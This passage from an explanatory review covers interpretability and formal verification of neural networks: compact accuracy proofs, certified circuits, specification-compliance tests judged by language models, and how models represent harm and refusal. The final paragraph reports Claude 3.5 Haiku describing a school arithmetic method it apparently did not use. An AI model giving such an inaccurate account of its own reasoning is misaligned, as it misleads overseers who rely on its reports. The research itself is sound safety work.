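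A more modest approach is to test a narrower claim. He and colleagues show what it takes to establish a claim such as "some pair of heads carries the answer in more than 90% of trials", which can be true even if several pairs do. They define D as the average information per intervention that separates the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting it needs on average at least

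ln(1/α) / D

interventions. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. For claims about circuits, D shrinks with the square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. A true rate of 91% therefore takes roughly 25 times as many interventions as a rate of 95%. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers established 220 of the 223 claims that they tested.

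### Which findings are most exposed

The claim that a network follows its specification means little without stating which maps are allowed and which inputs the claim covers. Even then, the network may follow a second specification equally well, like the xor network that passed the tests for both a division into conjuncts and a division into cases. The claim that a network does not follow its specification depends even more on the maps, because with unrestricted maps, any correct network that meets the theorem's assumptions follows every specification of its task. The negative claim can therefore only mean that no map of a certain kind works.

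Searches that choose among many possible parts are the least reliable for singling out one mechanism. Lepori and colleagues' masks succeeded even in random networks, as did Sutter and colleagues' maps, so only the ablations provide evidence about the trained networks. Quirke and colleagues' automated search could not reveal a rival method of addition, but their interventions on the carry are stronger evidence.

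Ablation with zeros can also exaggerate how much task-specific information neurons carry. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, which reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The values were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular city. This is a reason to be cautious about Csordás and colleagues' masks, which set weights to zero. Nikankin and colleagues also used zeros, but they compared questions that fit a neuron's pattern with questions that did not, which partly guards against this problem.

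Flexible maps are less of a problem for the bracket classifier, because Redwood Research replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and did not train a map to find the two tests. Its weakness is that some conditions rarely occur separately in the data. An alternative to the Clock would have to explain the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights, so it would probably still have the network use those frequencies but combine them differently.

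Transformers that Friedman and colleagues restricted to be programs are the least open to competing explanations, because the Python code describes the whole network exactly and researchers don't have to choose how to map the network onto a program. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from ordinary transformers are nearly as unambiguous when they are short and use only simple operations. If a line is still the network's own MLP, as in the program for brackets nested up to four deep, that line may still have several interpretations.

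## What this means for checking a model against its specification

If a network divides its task along the conjuncts of its specification, an inspector could check each conjunct alone, which might take far less work than checking the whole network. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of 40 brackets. Suppose the bracket classifier's heads for the equal-count test respond only to the number of opening brackets and to the first bracket. Any number from 1 to 39 can occur with either kind of first bracket, while 0 and 40 can each occur with only one, which makes 80 combinations. One string for each combination would therefore be enough to check this test on all 1.1 trillion strings.

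The depth test would take 860 more checks if its result at each position depended only on the position and the number of opening brackets from there to the end. The inspector would still have to check how the network combines the two tests.

### What a leak does to the proof

The 80 checks prove something only if the heads respond to nothing but the count and the first bracket. In the real classifier, one of the equal-count heads also responds to about half of the strings that fail only the depth test. Two strings with the same count and first bracket can therefore produce different values, so checking one proves nothing about the other.

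A small enough bound on the leak would fix the proof. Suppose that in all 80 checks the heads' contribution is on the right side of the threshold by at least 3, and that the rest of the string can change this contribution by at most 2. Then the test is right for every string. If the inspector can only show that the change is at most 4, the proof fails, even if no actual string causes a change that large. The bound has to be derived from the weights, because a rare string could exceed an average taken over sampled strings.

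The classifier also makes mistakes on strings designed to be difficult, so a proof could at most show that it is right on some minimum share of strings.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to prove such minimum shares. Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for every network of a given design, this number never exceeds that network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

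A program that always returns 0 as a lower bound on a network's accuracy is valid but useless. A program that tries every input returns the exact accuracy, but takes too long for most tasks. The researchers expected that knowing a network's mechanism would let them write programs between these extremes that prove a good bound with little computation.

The test used 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to give the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to try them all for comparison.

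The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it receives by 3.44. In a list with one 21 and three 20s, the 21 would get about 53% of the attention. The order of the list hardly matters.

This mechanism loosely matches a specification with two conjuncts, that the answer is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Copying handles the first conjunct, and the preference for larger numbers handles the second.

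The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this knowledge to different degrees. The table shows four of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Try only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also take the worst case of attention and copying separately | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
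| The same, without a correction for impossible combinations | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second strategy works because an attention head outputs a mixture, which, roughly speaking, can't favour a wrong answer more than its worst ingredient does. So if the network is right on every simpler list made from a list's largest number, its last number and one other number from it, the network is also right on the full list. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The bound drops because the program assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

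The third strategy is closest to checking each conjunct alone, and it shows how doing so can weaken the bound. A program that bounds two parts separately has to use the worst case for each, even though the two may never occur together. For example, suppose y is either 0 or 10, and one part contributes y to the margin while another contributes −y. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the program would give a bound of −10. The correction moves the average contribution of the second part, for each value of y, into the first part before taking the worst cases. In this experiment it raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

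### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues point out that a proof is in effect an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of a network to their worst possible values. Parts that barely affect the network's answers can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy that can be proven. One example is the direct route from the last number in the list to the output, which bypasses the attention head and contributes almost nothing. The researchers approximated this route with a simple pattern and bounded the remainder. The proven accuracy was 63.3% when they bounded the remainder carefully and about 0.0003% when they used a cruder method.

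The problem gets worse when a value passes through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small unexplained remainder. If the program bounds each remainder separately, it has to assume that they all reinforce one another. Slides for a talk about this work, the Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), give an example in which the true value is about 1.8 and the step-by-step bound is about 97. The slides also list growth that is exponential in the number of layers as an open problem.

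Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't reinforce one another in practice. One possible response is to replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments would be weaker, and an adversary might find the exceptions.

Compact proofs can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) examines explanations from mechanistic interpretability by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. It describes turning any explanation of a mechanism into a proof, then measuring how tight the bound is and how much computation the proof takes. Among the networks that find the largest number, those whose attention scores fitted the simple pattern better also had tighter bounds for the same amount of computation.

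### Modular addition as an area under a curve

A network can have a provable mechanism without dividing the task as its specification does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* derives bounds for the Pizza method, in which the MLP has to double an angle. The team studied a network that adds modulo 59 and has uniform attention. Each neuron receives a wave with some shift φ, and its output weights form a wave with a shift of almost exactly 2φ. With w for the frequency's angle per step, as before, the sum over many such neurons approximates

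∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the Clock gives to answer c, apart from the factor ⅔.

A standard way to estimate an integral is to fill the area under the curve with thin rectangles. Here every neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's shift determines the rectangle's position, and the neuron's weights determine its width.

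This gives an error bound that holds for every sum. A ReLU splits into x/2 and |x|/2, and the second term does the doubling. For that term, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so its height can't change much across a narrow rectangle. The maximum error therefore depends only on the rectangles' positions and widths, so one calculation covers all values of a, b and c. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of neurons, rather than with the square of the modulus, as it does when trying every sum.

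The measured errors for the main network's four frequencies were 3% to 5%, and the proven limits on those errors were 48% to 70%. The limits are loose partly because they ignore cancellation, when too much area in one place makes up for too little in another. They also apply only to the MLP's output and don't guarantee that any particular share of sums is correct. Still, a limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures part of what the MLP does.

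The team trained 150 more networks of the same kind, bringing the total to 151. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of those the measured errors were all below 10%, with a median proven limit of 40%.

The analysis also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula, even though the Clock requires multiplying the two inputs and uniform attention can't do that. The original account of the Pizza had missed the reason, which is that most neurons also carry a weak second frequency, twice the main one. The second frequency helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza's score is weakest.

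A computer can check these networks without such a proof by trying every input, since there are only 3,481 sums modulo 59 and 12,769 modulo 113. The proofs test researchers' understanding of the networks and are practice for tasks with too many inputs to try.

### A proof that exposed gaps in an explanation

The 14,400 possible pairs of permutations of five objects are also few enough to enumerate. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used these permutations to compare the matrix and coset accounts from the section on modular arithmetic. They found both patterns in the same neurons, along with structure that neither account had described.

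In the circuit built on four-by-four matrices, five evenly spaced points on a sphere represent the five objects, and each permutation rearranges the points. Each neuron corresponds to one object and one place. When active, it lowers the scores of answers that send that object to that place, and it stays inactive if the correct answer sends the object there. Together, the neurons for all 25 combinations leave the correct answer with the highest score.

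These parts resemble a specification that follows one object at a time, except that they eliminate wrong answers. But the proof depends on a symmetry that isn't in such a specification. In an idealised version of the circuit, an answer's score depends only on what remains after undoing both inputs. So if this version is right for one pair of permutations, it is right for every pair, and a single run is enough to check it. The program then calculates how far the real network can be from the ideal one, and counts the pairs for which the ideal network's margin is larger than this distance.

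This took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Out of 100 networks, 45 had a proven accuracy of at least 95%, while about half had a bound of 0%. Many of the failures were in networks that didn't follow the explanation, such as those with no neurons for certain combinations. The 55 networks without such departures had an average bound of 91.7%.

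The coset account on its own gave a bound of 0% for every network. This shows that the account leaves a lot out, which earlier interventions had not revealed. It doesn't refute the account, because the researchers may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary when they turned it into a proof. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be right, and the results still supported it.

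The program is valid even if the explanation is false. A false explanation only produces a low bound. Having several explanations that fit is therefore a less serious problem for someone who just wants to check a network's answers, since any of them will do if it gives a tight enough bound.

### Reusing a circuit after checking it

Engineers often build new systems from parts they have already tested. Quirke and colleagues tried this with a network that does addition. They copied the weights of an accurate addition network, which they had already analysed, into a larger untrained network and trained the larger one on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the 14 networks they built this way quickly became accurate at both.

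The inserted parts did not keep their original jobs, however. The researchers counted the inserted parts that each kind of question used in one such network:

| Kind of question | Inserted parts in use, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 42 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 |

A part that had only added two digits typically also learned to subtract each from the other. The team tried to prevent such changes by restoring the original weights every 100 steps, but this reduced accuracy. Because the parts changed during training, the researchers could no longer rely on their earlier analysis and had to examine the new networks.

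The new analysis was incomplete at first. The researchers had listed the parts that mattered by removing parts one at a time and seeing which removals made a difference. In a network for six-digit numbers, keeping only the listed parts preserved about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative answer. The list lacked some attention heads that pass on the borrow, subtraction's counterpart to the carry. Several heads delivered the same borrow, so removing any one of them had made little difference. Adding about ten parts back raised both figures to at least 94%.

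### Circuits with formal guarantees

Most of the explanations in earlier sections have been measured for agreement with the network but aren't guaranteed to match it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, accept an extracted program if it matches the network's answers on at least 90% of test inputs. Two papers from 2026 use *verifiers*, programs that either prove a property for every input in a defined set or report that they can't.

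Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit agrees with the network it comes from. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier must prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount for any image within a small distance of the chosen images. The algorithm tests the circuit's parts one at a time and removes a part if the proof succeeds without it.

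The usual method tests the circuit only on sample images. The certified circuits always agreed with the network throughout the region, and the table shows how often the sampled circuits did.

| Image classifier | Sampled circuits that agree throughout | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
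| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet images | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger. But the networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that today's verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

They also show that an algorithm that removes parts one at a time can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose a network has to output x₂ and a circuit computes

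x₂ xor x₁ xor x₁

The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so removing both leaves x₂, which is the correct output. Removing only one makes the output wrong, so each copy seems essential.

This kind of certificate compares a circuit with a network, so it doesn't show that either one meets a specification. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares circuits with a specification written as a short reference program. Its main task, closing a quotation with the right mark, is like the one that Gao and colleagues studied in sparse models.

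Somani first searched for circuits in a model about the size of GPT-2 small. The circuits kept failing on a few new prompts. For a similar task with two types of bracket, a circuit that was right on every prompt used to find it got 247 of 256 new prompts right. A second attempt got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it had not isolated a mechanism.

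He therefore changed the model. He replaced two attention heads with small written programs and froze everything else except the weights that belong to those heads. The final circuit for quotation marks has three connections and uses one of the programs. In 67 seconds, the verifier proved four properties for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts:

- The circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program.
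- Irrelevant text does not change the choice.
- Each connection is necessary for some prompts.
- Small disturbances of the final hidden values do not change the choice.

The proof covers only the choice between the two marks, not whether the model would write a quotation mark at all. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on an artificial input outside the set. Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to establish the first property, but not to show that it holds under every small disturbance.

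The rest of the model can do the task without the circuit. When Somani removed the two heads from the original model, it still chose correctly for 1,256 of the prompts. A proof about one circuit therefore doesn't establish what the rest of the model does, which could matter on inputs outside the prompt set.

Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". He also used a verifier to test explanations of circuits without changing the circuits. One program, proposed as an explanation of a quotation circuit, agreed with every example in the data, but the verifier found a short sequence for which the program and the circuit chose different quotation marks.

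### Rules in ordinary language

All these proofs need a specification that a computer can evaluate. Language model developers also publish specifications in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These describe how a model should behave in a wide range of situations, and a program can't check an answer against them the way it can check a sum.

Compliance tests therefore mostly measure behaviour, with another language model as the judge. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the judge one statement from a company's document, with examples of answers that do and don't follow it, and has it decide whether a new answer complies. When the judge and the tested model both came from the company that wrote the document, the scores were 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. Averages over three judges from different companies were similar. Those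 judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

A score may be low because the model broke the rule, because the judge misread it, or because the wording allows more than one reading. Judges also make mistakes on simpler questions. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a language model only had to decide whether an answer was a refusal. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 examples and was more likely to report a refusal that wasn't there than to miss a real one.

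### Recognising a case and acting on it

Many written rules have a condition and an action, such as declining a request if it is harmful. A model can break this rule because it doesn't detect the harm or because it detects the harm and answers anyway, and its behaviour is the same in both cases.

Research on the inside of language models suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal after it. The paper points out that failures at the two steps call for opposite remedies. If a model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, developers need to repair the link between recognition and refusal. If it doesn't recognise the harm, they need more or better safety training data.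 Refusal rates can't show which remedy is needed, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to find out from the values in the model's hidden layers.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar division in one multilingual model. Its middle layers contain a weak signal for harmfulness that is shared across languages, while the change that accompanies a refusal becomes large only in later layers. The two point in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in every layer (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). This helps explain how the model can detect harm in all the languages tested but refuse less consistently in some. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* reaches the same conclusion about languages with little training data.

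These findings fit a mechanism that divides the rule into its condition and its action. However, the studies rely on their test data's labels for harmfulness, and the specification may define it differently, so the findings don't show that a model tests the condition its developer wrote. Reading a signal in the middle layers also doesn't prove that later layers use it.

### Does the mechanism have to match the text?

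One view is that developers should make the mechanism match the specification. If each rule has its own part of the model, an inspector can trace a failure to one rule, and a developer who changes a rule knows which part to check again. Somani's work supports a limited form of this view. He obtained a proof for a moderately sized model only after building the written program into it, but the result covers one narrow task, and the rest of the model kept its own way of doing that task.

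The opposite view is that a mechanism only has to be general and reliable. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of addition on circles, describing evidence that a language model uses the same compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first translates the months into numbers. Nobody would write a specification of the calendar this way, but a circuit that handles many kinds of addition could justify more trust than a separate rule for each.

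For tasks with a formal specification, the proofs in this section support the second view. Their bounds come from an integral for the Pizza and from a symmetry for permutations. The proofs need a decomposition with small, bounded errors, and one that matches the specification doesn't help if its errors are large or unbounded. A developer may still prefer a matching decomposition because it is easier to maintain.

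The first obstacle to checking a model against a rule in ordinary language is that the rule lacks a formal definition. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any formally defined measure of performance, but it also needs a precise description of the possible inputs. Until someone supplies both for a word like "harmful", compliance can't be proved with either kind of mechanism. Evidence from inside the model can still help diagnose failures, such as when a model detects harm but doesn't act on it.

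Some rules also concern the mechanism, such as a requirement that a model describe its own reasoning truthfully. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it gave the correct answer and then described the method taught in school, which it had apparently not used. It would pass a test of its arithmetic. To check whether it followed the rule, an inspector has to compare its description with what happened inside the network.
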